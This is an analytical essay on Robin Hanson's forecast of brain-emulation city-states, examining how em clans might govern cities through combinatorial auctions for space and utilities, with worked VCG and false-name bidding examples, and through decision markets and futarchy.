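# Governance of emulation city-states by decision markets and auctions

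## Brain emulations, clans and city-states

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of one particular human brain, faithful enough to think, talk and work as that person would. Nobody has built one. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts what would follow if ems became cheap, using standard results from economics and the other social sciences, with some physics. In his scenario, ems do nearly all the work and live in a few hot, dense cities that govern themselves. Copies of about a thousand original people earn most of the wages. Biological humans live outside these cities and support themselves mostly from investments.

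Hanson also expects these city-states to adopt institutions that few governments use today. They would divide up space and utilities through auctions for whole packages of goods, and choose between proposed policies with the help of betting markets that forecast each one's results. Whether such a society would keep its many factions in balance or help one authority to rule depends heavily on what ems are and how they live.

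### From a scan to a worker

Hanson likes to explain ems by comparison with porting software, as he did in an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. If someone wants to move a program from an old computer to a new one, a programmer could write a new version, but that requires a good understanding of the original. The programmer could instead use an emulator, a layer of software that makes the new machine behave like the old one, so that the program runs as before without anyone needing to know how it works.

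For a brain, the emulator would consist of models of how each type of brain cell responds to signals. The program would come from a scan of one person's brain that shows which cells it has and how they connect. With good enough models, a good enough scan and a fast enough computer, the emulation would wake up with that person's memories and temperament, and it might not believe at first that it is an emulation.

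Unlike a human, an em can copy itself, store backups, and change speed by moving to different hardware. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. His typical em is a "kilo-em", which runs at a thousand times human speed and experiences about 2.7 years in one calendar day.

### Assumptions and inferences

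Much of the book is inference, but it starts from premises that Hanson does not try to prove:

- Ems are possible and cheap, and they can copy themselves and run at different speeds.
- Ems resist redesign. Brains remain poorly understood, so engineers can make a limited set of tweaks and little else.
- Other kinds of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which leaves a long period of high demand for em labour.
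- Markets are competitive and regulation is light.
- The em world has settled down. Hanson describes an equilibrium and mostly leaves the transition aside.

Hanson concludes from these premises that wages would be low, clans would dominate, cities would be giant and new institutions would emerge. His numbers fall between premises and conclusions, since he picked values that seemed either most likely or simplest to work with. He puts the odds that the whole forecast is accurate below one in a thousand. His forecast about government depends heavily on the premise of light regulation. He accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but he thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

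The premise about other AI has not held. In a talk on the book, Hanson based it on estimates from AI researchers, who told him that their fields had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way in twenty years, which implies two to four centuries in all. A 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts human-level AI probably five to ten years away and well ahead of any human emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no method had yet recorded individual spikes from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and Mineault (2026) noted in September, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, that nobody had uploaded even a fly. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, with an error of 20 to 50 years, and expects that emulation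 to be a generic brain that draws on data from many people.

A generic brain would have no single original, so it could not found a clan in Hanson's sense. His forecast applies only to a world where cheap emulations of particular people came first.

### Why copying drives wages down

The core of the wage argument predates the book. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having more people like herself around. If someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which it would if a lawyer's wages covered some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow money for its hardware, as long as wages were high enough to repay the loan.

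Most lawyers may refuse such offers, but their refusal has almost no effect on the result, because the few who accept can keep making copies until the wage for contract law falls near the lowest that any one of them will accept. Many of the other lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of the same woman now make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

How low is the floor? Hanson broke it down for Gizmodo in a way that amounts to a small formula:

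wage ≈ h + T/n + p

Here h is the cost of renting and running enough hardware for one em brain, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of copies that share that training, and p is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job. When n is large, T/n is tiny, which leaves mainly h and p. For example, if training cost as much as ten years of hardware rent and a million copies shared the cost equally, each copy's share would be about five minutes' rent. In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities, once a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks.

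The wage premium for talent also mostly disappears. A gifted lawyer is as easy to copy as a janitor, so she costs about the same to hire, and employers hire more lawyers.

The book sets two conditions for this, in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes at Econlib. Enough ems must be willing to copy themselves, and ems must not have organised to avoid competing with each other. The lawyer in the 1994 example would meet the first condition. The second seems less likely to hold, because Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families of copies might centralise decisions about how many copies to make in order to control prices. A cartel among a thousand such families is much easier to imagine than one among billions of separate workers, and its members would have good reason to seek political protection for it.

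### Clans

A clan is the set of all em copies of one original human. In a human labour market, the best worker can fill only one job, so less productive workers find jobs too. With ems, an employer can fill every vacancy with copies of the best candidate. Larger clans also spread training costs over more copies and give employers a longer record to judge them by. Hanson concludes that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name such as "John". These clans would know each other very well and discriminate against less common ones.

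Hanson's main scenario has a thousand clans rather than one because different jobs suit different people. He noted in 1994 that a large family of copies might do badly in trades where creativity matters, because its members think too much alike. The figure of a thousand is uncertain, and Hanson treats a much larger number of viable clans as one alternative to this scenario. According to the publisher's abstract of *Variations*, the chapter on these alternatives, the top few clans slowly gain share as the era goes on.

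The unity of each clan matters more for politics than the exact number of clans. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than humans trust their families or even their identical twins. Clans would borrow, bear legal liability, negotiate over labour and take part in politics as units, and each would try to stop its members from arguing or competing with one another. A city of billions of ems might therefore have only about a thousand significant political actors.

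Caplan doubts that ems would be political actors. In a longer critique at Econlib (2016), he asks why anyone would copy ambitious, quarrelsome people when they could copy humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. If ems were like that, he argues in a follow-up there, biological humans would stay in charge of politics and business. If ems were instead psychologically like other humans, he expects they would turn on their owners. He calculates that a 0.5 per cent risk of ems expropriating humanity in each em generation amounts to a risk of about 40 per cent in each human year. That figure implies about a hundred em generations a year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed (kilo-ems) and a generation lasted 25 years, there would be forty, and the yearly risk would be about 18 per cent.

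Hanson concedes part of this. His successful ems are agreeable and conscientious as well as smart. But he also ranks them with today's heads of state and billionaires, and in a comment under Caplan's critique he said that control is not always easy, since stockholders have little of it over public firms. I think the logic of the contract lawyer also supports him, because the clans that grow are the ones that want more copies of themselves and can pay for them. Such a clan can be very obliging at work and still have interests to defend in city politics.

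### Spurs and safes

A spur is a copy that an em makes for one short task, after which the copy ends or retires. Ems typically split off spurs at the start of the working day, and none outlasts it. Many run for about a subjective hour. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Part of the saving presumably comes from avoiding rest and leisure. If a regular em works 12 hours in 24, a copy that exists only while it works needs half the hardware time for the same work. Nobody keeps what the spur learned, but Hanson still thinks spurs would do most em work. He also thinks ems would see the end of a spur as something they chose not to remember rather than as a death.

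*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, finds it hard to believe that spurs would accept their own ending. Each spur is a full emulation of a human mind, so ending them looks like a large source of conflict, although the review grants that a spur with only enough energy and computing time for its task has little scope to plan a revolt. The doubt matters for government because Hanson expects em rulers to put their own spurs in positions of high trust, and a spur is a reliable guard only while it accepts its own ending.

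Spurs also allow what Hanson calls a safe, a sealed computation in which copies examine secret information and return only a very small answer. If a mayor claims to have good but secret reasons for a policy and a citizen is suspicious, each can send a spur into the safe. The mayor's spur lays out the evidence and the citizen's spur questions it. The safe then releases a single bit, yes or no, and both spurs end. The citizen learns only whether a copy of himself agreed after seeing the evidence.

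The attraction is that the citizen has to trust his own copy but hardly needs to trust the mayor. He does need to trust that the box stays sealed and that the evidence inside is genuine, since his spur cannot leave to check it. Repeated use also leaks more information than it seems to, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million. Still, human governments have nothing comparable. Hanson imagines police spurs that search private records and report only the crimes they find.

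### Why ems gather in cities

Ems meet in virtual reality, so their brains don't have to move. This works well only if signals pass between the brains faster than the participants can react. For kilo-ems, Hanson gives a limit of 15 kilometres, which is consistent with a human reaction time of a tenth of a second. A kilo-em, running a thousand times faster, would react in a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light travels 30 kilometres, or 15 each way. The limit shrinks in proportion to speed, from 15,000 kilometres for ems at human speed to 1.5 kilometres for ems ten times faster than kilo-ems.

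Physical travel is far worse. A 15-kilometre trip that takes a vehicle a quarter of an hour lasts more than ten subjective days for a kilo-em, which gives ems a strong reason to make things locally.

Ems gain from being near one another for the same reasons that humans do, and congestion limits the growth of their cities less, because they can commute by virtual reality. Hanson therefore expects most ems to live in a few very large cities. Speed and city size constrain each other, so typical em speeds may slowly fall as cities spread and signals take longer to cross them. Communication between cities is slower still. A kilo-em would wait at least half a subjective minute for a reply from a city 5,000 kilometres away. Ems could do business with that delay, but it would be more like correspondence than conversation, which gives some reason to expect that each city would run its own affairs.

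### Why expect new institutions?

Hanson thinks competition selects institutions much as it selects machines. The em economy weeds out unproductive firms and practices faster than today's economy, so an arrangement that wastes less should spread even if it seems odd at first. Besides auctions and decision markets, his candidates include random juries of voters and the sale of votes and citizenship. He also argues in *Em City By Combo Auction*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that rapid growth would force rapid changes in business, law and politics, and that places competing to host the first em cities may be open to radical changes.

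The argument about timing is strongest for the earliest cities. The first ems run near human speed, so an economy that doubles every month would seem to them to change very fast. But a kilo-em lives through about 82 years in that month, so it would experience the mature em economy as doubling roughly once in a human lifetime, far more slowly than the human economy does now. Ems in that economy would feel no great hurry to rebuild their government. Selection is also weaker among a handful of giant cities than among thousands of firms, since there are fewer experiments and fewer failures to learn from.

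Caplan is even more sceptical, and thinks something as simple as zoning could hold back em growth. He expects the reply that ems will start wherever the rules are friendliest, but says even those places have plenty of regulatory hurdles, especially for technologies that threaten those in power. If he is right, the first em cities would start with ordinary planning offices, which better institutions would have to replace later.

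An ordinary planning office would struggle to manage Hanson's em city. Cooling pipes fill about half the city's volume. Faster ems and those with highly interconnected tasks compete for the centre, although the very fastest often settle at the edges. The value of a block of computers to its owner depends on which ems run nearby and on how much power, cooling and communication capacity reaches it, all of which can change within days.

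## Combinatorial auctions for city space and utilities

Hanson proposes a combinatorial auction in place of the planning office. Bidders name prices for packages of goods, and a computer looks for the set of compatible bids with the highest total. The method suits goods that are worth more together than apart. For example, a clan that needs two adjoining blocks of computers and the cooling to run them has little use for one block without cooling. If the city sold these goods one at a time, the clan could buy some of them and fail to get the rest.

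Hanson worked on combinatorial auctions as a graduate student in the 1990s. In three blog posts on consecutive days, he applied the idea to an office, then a city, then an em city. The first post, *Office By Combo Auction* on Overcoming Bias, imagines colleagues who are moving to a new building. Each has a budget of money or points and bids on features such as a window, a closed door or a short walk to particular people. After each round the workers see a tentative floor plan, so they need to refine only the bids that could still change it. Hanson admits that workers would bid too little for conference rooms, because each wants one nearby but would rather others paid for it.

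### From an office to an em city

In *City By Combo Auction* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson applies combinatorial auctions to a new city district. Developers, shops, employers and schools bid for land, views, distance to jobs and parks, and limits on nearby noise, and state what limits they would accept on their own noise. The winning assignment determines who gets which land, how high they may build, where the roads and power stations go, and which local rules apply.

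The em version, also on Overcoming Bias, replaces land and views with the needs of densely packed computers. A bidder could specify:

- the volume, shape and orientation of a space, and the openings for swapping parts
- power and cooling, with a price limit for each
- signal distance to particular other residents
- the weight and strain that the structure must bear, including in an earthquake
- how much vibration and leakage may come in, and how much may go out
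- the chance of an explosion, and whether the same event could destroy distant backups
- the legal rules for disputes with neighbours
- how long each commitment lasts, and the penalty for breaking it

When bids include legal rules, two neighbours' bids are compatible only if both accept the same rules for disputes between them. The auction would therefore set legal boundaries as well as physical ones.

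Utility companies bid too. A cooling company might offer to supply certain blocks with a set capacity at a set price, if it gets room for its pipes. Pipes take up space that could hold computers, which matters in a city where cooling fills half the volume. Hanson would spend the auction revenue on city services in the ordinary city, while in the em city it would cover the fixed costs of utilities and repay the investors who built the city.

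Cities also change, so Hanson proposes repeating the auction each period. A bidder can ask for an option to keep similar space at the same price later, and can name the compensation due if the city revokes it. Suppose a clan pays 6 for a block and its option carries compensation of 3. The city gains from evicting the clan only if a newcomer will pay more than 9. If rents rose in step with an economy that doubles every month, newcomers could pay that after about 18 days. A kilo-em would experience those 18 days as nearly fifty years. Options also have a cost for the city, which gives up the chance of a better tenant. Hanson suggests that futures markets in later winning bids could estimate this cost.

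Hanson proposes these auctions as a way to coordinate a city without giving anyone the power of a political boss. He notes that most of the infrastructure that makes big American cities great dates from the era of political machines, when a dominant party could coordinate the whole city. Americans broke up the machines because they disliked unchecked power. Zoning boards now do much of the machines' work. They often serve their own neighbourhoods well but fail to coordinate with one another. When every district limits density to keep out the poor, for example, the city has nowhere to house workers it needs. A single developer who owned all the land could bargain with everybody, but that developer would hold much the same power as a machine boss.

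The auction would still allow exclusion, since his list for ordinary cities lets bidders ask for limits on who lives nearby. But rich residents would have to outbid the employers who want workers close by, whereas a zoning board lets them exclude people for free.

### Choosing the winners and setting their payments

Economists call the auctioneer's task winner determination. Let each bid j offer an amount bⱼ for a package of blocks, and let xⱼ be 1 if the auctioneer accepts the bid and 0 if not. The task is then:

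maximise Σ bⱼxⱼ over all bids j

subject to: for every block k, Σ xⱼ ≤ 1 over the bids j that include k

The second line prevents the auctioneer from selling any block twice. An auction for Hanson's city would need many more constraints, including ones for power and vibration, and would subtract the suppliers' prices from the total.

In an auction for two blocks, X and Y, clan A bids 10 for the pair and nothing for either block alone. Clan B bids 6 for X, and clan C bids 6 for Y. B and C win because their bids total 12.

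Hanson's posts leave open what winners should pay. If they simply paid their bids, B and C would need to offer more than 10 between them, and each would want the other to offer most of it. This is the conference-room problem again. The standard answer in theory is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which charges each winner for the loss that its presence causes to the other bidders:

payment of i = (best total without i) − (value that the others get when i takes part)

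Without B, the best total is A's 10. With B present, the other bidders' total is 6, all of it from C. B therefore pays 10 − 6 = 4, and C pays 4 by the same reasoning. B cannot lower this price by bidding less, since it pays 4 whenever it bids above 4 and loses the block if it bids below that. Honest bidding is the best strategy whatever the others do.

The city gives up revenue to get honest bids. It collects 8, although A was willing to pay 10. Once suppliers take part, it can even lose money. Suppose a tenant values a cooled block at 10, and the only cooling company needs 6 to serve it. VCG charges the tenant 6, which is the cost it imposes, but pays the company 10, because there would be no deal without the company. The city has to cover the remaining 4, which is a problem if auction revenue is supposed to pay for the utilities. *Designing Large-Scale Auction Markets* (Schwarz, 2022) describes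 how electricity markets handle a related difficulty by using approximate market prices and having an outside party make side payments to bidders who would otherwise lose by winning.

The textbook model also assumes that bidders care only about what they win. Hanson's ems care who their neighbours are, so a bid may have to cover where several other parties end up. VCG can handle this in principle, but the number of arrangements a bidder might want to price grows enormously.

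### Copies as false bidders

VCG also requires the auctioneer to know which bidders belong to the same clan. Suppose B and C drop out, and a new clan, D, values the blocks at 4.5 each, or 9 for the pair. If D bids honestly, A wins and pays 9. But D can send two copies posing as unrelated bidders, one bidding 9 for X and the other 9 for Y. Their total of 18 beats A's 10, and each copy pays 10 − 9 = 1. D gets both blocks for 2, although A values them more, and the city's revenue falls from 9 to 2. If each copy had bid 10, D would have paid nothing.

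Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that a better payment rule cannot fully solve this. No combinatorial auction can always choose the most valuable assignment and also make honest bidding under one name every bidder's best strategy. Their proof works with the numbers above:

1. When B and C win against A, neither can owe much more than 4, because each could have bid just over 4 and still won.
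2. A single clan that values each block at 6 could pose as B and C and pay about 8. To remove the temptation, the auction must charge it no more than about 8 when it bids under one name.
3. D can then claim to be that clan. It bids 12 for the pair under its own name, beats A and pays about 8 for blocks that it values at 9.

So an auction that removes the reason to split a bid creates a reason to exaggerate one.

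The trick can backfire if a clan cannot see its rivals' bids. If B and C had still been bidding 6 for each block, D's copies would have won and paid 6 apiece, a total of 12 for blocks worth 9. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that VCG still achieves a reasonable share of the best total under some assumptions, if bidders know each other's values and settle into a stable pattern. But *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) points out that many of the reassuring results assume bidders never risk bidding more than the goods are worth to them, and D's copies took that risk.

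Yokoo and colleagues were worried about people bidding under several email addresses. Ems make the problem much worse. An auctioneer can weed out extra email addresses by insisting on meeting each bidder, but a copy of D would pass that test because it really is a separate person with its own hardware and money. Members of a clan are also less likely than human conspirators to cheat each other.

Treating each clan as one bidder would make this trick unprofitable. D's two bids would count as a single bid of 18 for the pair, and D would pay 10 and lose money. Hanson already expects clans to bear legal liability as units, and anyone with permission to inspect copies of one brain should be able to recognise them fairly easily. But copies who run unrelated businesses would have to bid through their clan, so whoever leads the clan would decide which of them get space. This would strengthen the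 factions that dominate the city.

It would also not prevent collusion between clans. Yokoo and colleagues give an example with two bidders who prefer different blocks. Each values its favourite at 10, the other block at 9 and the pair at 18. If both bid honestly, each wins its favourite and pays 8. If each hides its interest in the other's favourite, both pay nothing. With only about a thousand major clans, such deals would not be hard to arrange.

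Another remedy is to use core-selecting rules, which raise what the winners pay until no group of losers could offer the seller a better deal. B and C would then pay 5 each, to match A's offer of 10. D's two copies would also have to pay 10 between them, so D would stay out. However many names a clan uses, its rivals' offers set a minimum on what those names pay in total, and that minimum is at least the VCG price the clan would have faced with the same bids under one name. But these rules weaken the incentive to bid honestly. Under the most common version, B could bid 5 instead of 6 and pay 4.5 instead of 5. For a city of copies, the protection against false names seems worth this drawback.

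Some auctions are fully proof against false names. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2000), in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*, designed one that did better in simulations than selling everything as a single bundle, though that is a weak benchmark. The 2019 paper on VCG also cites a limit on all such designs. Under reasonable conditions, their worst-case value with m items is at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible, which is two thirds for two blocks and under 2 per cent for 125.

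Yokoo and colleagues also found that VCG is safe when each new bidder adds less to the total the more bidders there already are, as happens when bidders see the goods as substitutes. City blocks often fail this condition. In the example, C adds nothing if only A is present but adds 2 once B joins. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, showed that it isn't even enough for every bidder to value each extra item less than the one before.

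*False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies a bidder who enters an auction under several names, waits for the result, and then withdraws some of them. Spurs would suit this tactic, because a spur can bid in the morning and end in the evening. To prevent it, the city would have to require deposits or hold the clan to every bid its copies make.

### How hard is the computation?

Winner determination is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and such a method would also solve many other hard problems. Lehmann and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a total within a factor of about the square root of the number of items. A simple greedy method guarantees at least half the best total if every bidder values extra items less and less, but that condition fails in Hanson's city, where bidders want blocks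 that go together.

Until October 2026, theorists could add a stronger warning based on the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows as 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), multiplied by a polynomial, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently reached a similar result.

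This matters for auctions because many other claims of hardness depended on the hypothesis, including the claim that Clique takes exponential time. Clique is the problem of finding a large group of points that are all connected to each other. If each point is a bid and each line connects two compatible bids, a set of winning bids is a clique. The main reason to think that an auctioneer's worst-case work must grow exponentially with the number of bids therefore no longer holds.

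The new algorithm changes nothing for an actual auctioneer. Winner determination is still NP-hard, and whether NP-hard problems have fast general solutions (the P versus NP question) is still open. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers everything that could fit in a computer. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods practical solvers already use.

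Those solvers do well on real problems with suitable structure. Schwarz simulated a market for road space in Berlin, where the goods were time slots on more than 34,000 road segments. The problem had over a million variables and 250,000 constraints, and the solver finished within 15 minutes. A kilo-em would experience that as about ten days, which is acceptable when allocating a lease but too slow for handling a sudden power shortage.

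Schwarz made the Berlin market manageable by designing a compact bidding language. A driver's service provider could name several acceptable routes for one journey instead of pricing every combination of streets. Without such a language, pricing packages becomes impractical for bidders before computing the result becomes impractical. A proposed American spectrum auction had 14 licences in each of 406 areas, which makes 15^406 possible packages, a number with 478 digits. Even an em that assigned a hundred spurs to the task could price only a tiny fraction of them.

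Hanson suggests giving the search for the best assignment to competing calculators. This is sensible because a proposed assignment is easy to check even when the best one is hard to find, and the city can take whichever submitted assignment has the highest total. But two assignments with almost equal totals may put different clans in the centre. If the search stops before anyone has proved which assignment is best, whoever decides when to stop has some power over who wins. The calculators would also have to see everyone's bids, and Hanson can only stipulate that they keep the bids secret.

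### The record of real auctions

Package auctions of real estate are at least a century old. In 1922 the US government sold 70 residential sites in Alameda, California. Separate bids came to $164,243.50, but a single bid of $350,000 for all 70 won on appeal. *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022) describes this sale in a survey of real-world auctions. The largest sums come from radio spectrum licences, which had raised over $50 billion in combinatorial auctions by May 2020, $44 billion of it in eight auctions. Governments evidently trust the format with valuable assets, but these totals don't show that package bidding raised the revenue, since the licences would have been valuable under any rules.

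Evidence from public services and freight says more about the packages themselves. These are figures from Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg (2024), in *Online Appendix B*:

| Auction | Scale | Use of package bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| London buses, 1995–2001 | About $900 million a year | Most bidders in auctions of seven or more routes made at least one | Package discounts of 5–8% |
| Swedish buses, 2003–04 | Several local governments | Won 30–85% of contracts | Package discounts of 1.7–4.95% |
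| Helsinki buses, 1997–2009 | 64 contracts by 2005 | About 9% of bids in early auctions | Ended when a regional body took over |
| Danish snow removal, 2013 | 97 contracts | 5 of 103 suppliers | 51 suppliers won contracts |
| Truck freight for large firms, 1988–2002 | Over $8 billion | Under 10% of routes | Savings of over $500 million |

The gains are modest, and the discounts may overstate them, since a bidder can make a package look cheap by raising its prices for the separate routes. Chile's auctions of school meals for 2.5 million children seem to have done better, although the reported saving is $40 million a year in the survey and $100 million in its appendix. Chile's auctions of electricity capacity produced high prices and poor coverage, because the organisers struggled to pursue low cost and wide coverage at once. This would probably be harder in an em city, which would have many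 more aims.

The table also shows that some bidders seldom use packages. Trucking firms found them slow and hard to put together, and shippers rarely accepted them. In laboratory experiments, bidders picked a few packages out of thousands, which was a main source of waste.

Two cases come closer to Hanson's city. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) describes the first, an exchange inside Google where engineering teams bid for bundles of computing resources. The operator sets starting prices based on how busy each pool of resources is, then raises them in a clock auction to find the winners. The design allows a new auction about every week. But the teams all work for one company, which can overrule the market.

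The other case is a building in Amsterdam, where the housing corporation Stadgenoot auctioned 7,000 square metres of floor space in May 2011. It divided the space into 125 lots on seven floors and let tenants combine lots into homes or businesses. Goossens, Onderstal and colleagues used laboratory experiments to choose the pricing and the feedback between rounds, as they report in *Combinatorial auction design for real-estate markets*. A hundred bidders placed 700 bids, 30 of them won, and the auction filled 95 per cent of the space. Stadgenoot held one more such auction in June and then stopped, because it put up no more buildings of that size. This is good evidence that strangers can divide up a building by auction, but weaker evidence for a city, where the same tenants would return every period with existing leases and grudges from earlier auctions.

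### Who writes the rules?

Stadgenoot also made many planning decisions before anyone bid. It required each package to consist of adjacent lots on one floor, with access to the hallway and the utility shaft, and it reserved minimum shares of the space for residential, commercial and social tenants. Such rules cut the number of valid packages to 1,214. Most of these rules are sensible, but somebody in Hanson's city would have to make thousands of similar decisions.

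How an auctioneer divides the goods can matter more than the bidding. An American spectrum sale in the 1990s split the country into almost 500 licence areas. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues cite a study estimating that efficiency would have been 48 per cent higher if the government had instead given four large regional licences to the four bidders who valued them most. Regulators also cap how much any one bidder may win, reserve blocks for newcomers, and set minimum prices by methods few outsiders can follow. A cap on each clan's share of the centre might best protect the city against a takeover, but it would work only if the city could tell which clan each copy belonged to.

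Some private buyers go further and change the rules after the bids are in, for example by limiting the number of winners, then rerun the computation to see which result they prefer. A company may do this with its own money, but a city official who did it would regain most of the discretion that Hanson wants to abolish, and could cite the computation to justify the result.

Clans could also exploit the rules to raise what their rivals pay. Jonathan Levin and Andrzej Skrzypacz found that a popular spectrum auction format leaves room for predatory bids that cost the bidder little or nothing (Stanford GSB, 2016). The same can happen under VCG in the two-block example. If A knows that it will lose to B and C, it can raise its bid from 10 to 11.9. It still loses and pays nothing, but B and C now pay 5.9 each instead of 4. Clans that expect to compete for generations would have a motive to do this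 often.

A dishonest auctioneer could do the same by inventing a bid. This is one reason companies tend to prefer auctions in which winners pay what they bid. Ems have an unusually good defence, since each bidder could send a spur into a safe to inspect all the bids and give a one-bit report on whether the auctioneer followed the rules. The safe would also protect the bids from leaks, but the inspection would not show whether the rules were fair.

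The founders also could not write good rules once and never revise them. Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that nobody can foresee what an em city will need to auction. One suggested that radiation levels might become a major consideration, and another that software interfaces and programming languages might matter as much as location. Whoever adds items to the list of things to auction can favour the clans that care about them.

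Hanson accepts that officials might leak bids or bias the rules, but thinks his system would be far less corruptible than today's. He suggests letting decision markets choose the basic rules, which would help the city avoid rules that make it poorer as a whole. But a rule that transfers the city centre from one clan to another might leave total output unchanged, in which case a market that forecast only total output would give no grounds for rejecting it.

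## How decision markets choose between policies

Hanson would also use decision markets for the city's larger choices. Decision markets build on prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose payment depends on a future event. If a contract that pays 1 credit when the power fails this week sells for 0.20, traders as a group put the chance of a failure at about 20 per cent. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. A decision market uses similar contracts to forecast the results of a policy before the city decides whether to adopt it.

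### From a forecast to a decision

Suppose an em city is considering a new cooling main. Building it would cost 3 per cent of the city's value, and the pipe would displace computers worth another 2 per cent. Better cooling would let the remaining hardware run faster, which most engineers think is worth 9 per cent. A decision market could settle the question like this:

1. The city picks an outcome measure. Here it is the city's total value in thirty days, on a scale where 100 means that the city has kept pace with the rest of the em economy.
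2. The city opens two markets in contracts that pay 1 credit for each point on the scale. Trades in one market count only if the city builds the main, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't.
3. An engineer who expects 106 with the main buys a "build" contract from a sceptic who expects 103. They agree on a price of 104.5, so each expects to gain 1.5.
4. When trading closes, the price is 104 in the "build" market and 100 in the other. The city has promised to build if the difference is at least 1, so it builds.
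5. The city cancels every trade in the "don't build" market and returns the money.
6. Thirty days later the city measures 107. The engineer makes a profit of 2.5 and the sceptic loses the same amount.

Thirty days is about 82 years for a kilo-em, so the engineer would probably sell her contract long before then, or leave it to her clan. The result was 107, so her forecast was better than the sceptic's. This doesn't prove that building the main was the right decision, because nobody can observe how the city would have done without it.

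Markets can produce the same forecasts without cancelling trades. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of whether moving troops would lead to war. A bank accepts $1 and issues four contracts, one for each combination of moving or not moving and war or no war. Exactly one will pay $1, so the bank takes no risk. The price of "move and war" divided by the combined price of the two "move" contracts gives the market's estimate of the chance of war if the troops move. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) recommends this arrangement over cancelled trades. One advantage is that the prices also show how likely traders think each decision is.

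### Paying for the forecasts

Few people will bet on the cooling main if they suspect that the only person on the other side is the engineer who designed it. Hanson points out that an ordinary market fails when everyone knows that one person has all the information, since nobody wants to trade with that person. His solution is the logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated trader that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. If there are n possible outcomes and the automated trader has sold qᵢ contracts on outcome i, the price of the next small amount is:

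price of i = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qₖ/b), summed over all outcomes k

The sponsor chooses b. With a larger b, a trade of a given size moves the price less, so a trader can buy more before the price reflects what she knows.

The sponsor can calculate its maximum loss in advance. A trader who moves the price of outcome i from p to p′ makes a net gain of b ln(p′/p) if i happens. The sum of these gains over all trades is b ln(final price/starting price), because the intermediate prices cancel, and this sum is the sponsor's loss. If all n outcomes start at the same price, that price is 1/n, and the final price can't exceed 1, so the loss is at most b ln n. With b = 1,000 credits and two outcomes, the maximum is 693 credits, however many people trade. With a hundred outcomes, it is only 4,605 credits.

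A subsidy of that size may still reward useful information very little. Suppose the city divides its 0-to-200 scale between a "high" contract, which pays the final measure divided by 200, and a "low" contract, which pays 1 credit minus that amount. Both start at 0.50, equivalent to 100 points. An engineer who knows that the main would bring the city to 104 can buy about 80 "high" contracts for 40.8 credits, which moves the price to 0.52. She expects 41.6 credits back, a profit of 0.8 credits for information worth 4 per cent of the city.

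The city can do much better by having the contract cover only 90 to 110 points. The engineer would then move the price from 0.50 to 0.70 and expect to earn about 82 credits, with the same maximum subsidy. The contract would no longer distinguish among results below 90 or among results above 110, which matters if a boom or slump is likely. Her expected profit must also be multiplied by the chance that the city builds, because her trade is void otherwise. A clan can use a spur to investigate a cooling main for the price of an hour's computing, so it needs less reward than a human consultant.

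### Futarchy

*Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes futarchy, a form of government that uses decision markets. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement afterward, while speculators would choose policies. A proposal would become law if the price of welfare conditional on adopting it were clearly higher than the price conditional on rejecting it.

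Hanson bases his case on the assumptions that democracies fail largely because they don't combine the information people already have, that it isn't very hard to tell afterwards whether a nation is rich and happy or poor and miserable, and that betting markets are the best institution we know of for combining information. The first two are open to dispute in a city of rival clans. A policy may fail there because half the clans would lose by it, even though everyone agrees what it would do.

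Hanson suggests starting with GDP and adding measures of health, leisure, happiness and the environment. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* proposes that independent agencies measure welfare, that its definition rest mainly on outcomes, and that courts be able to strike down some changes to the definition. The last two rules help stop representatives from choosing policies themselves, which they could do by adding, for example, kilometres of cooling pipe to the definition. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson says he would use one standard measure for nearly all big choices, which makes it harder to pick a measure that suits a favoured policy.

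### What should the city measure?

For ems, Hanson forecasts a more commercial version. Competitive clans and cities may commit themselves to decision markets that promote profit or long-term influence.

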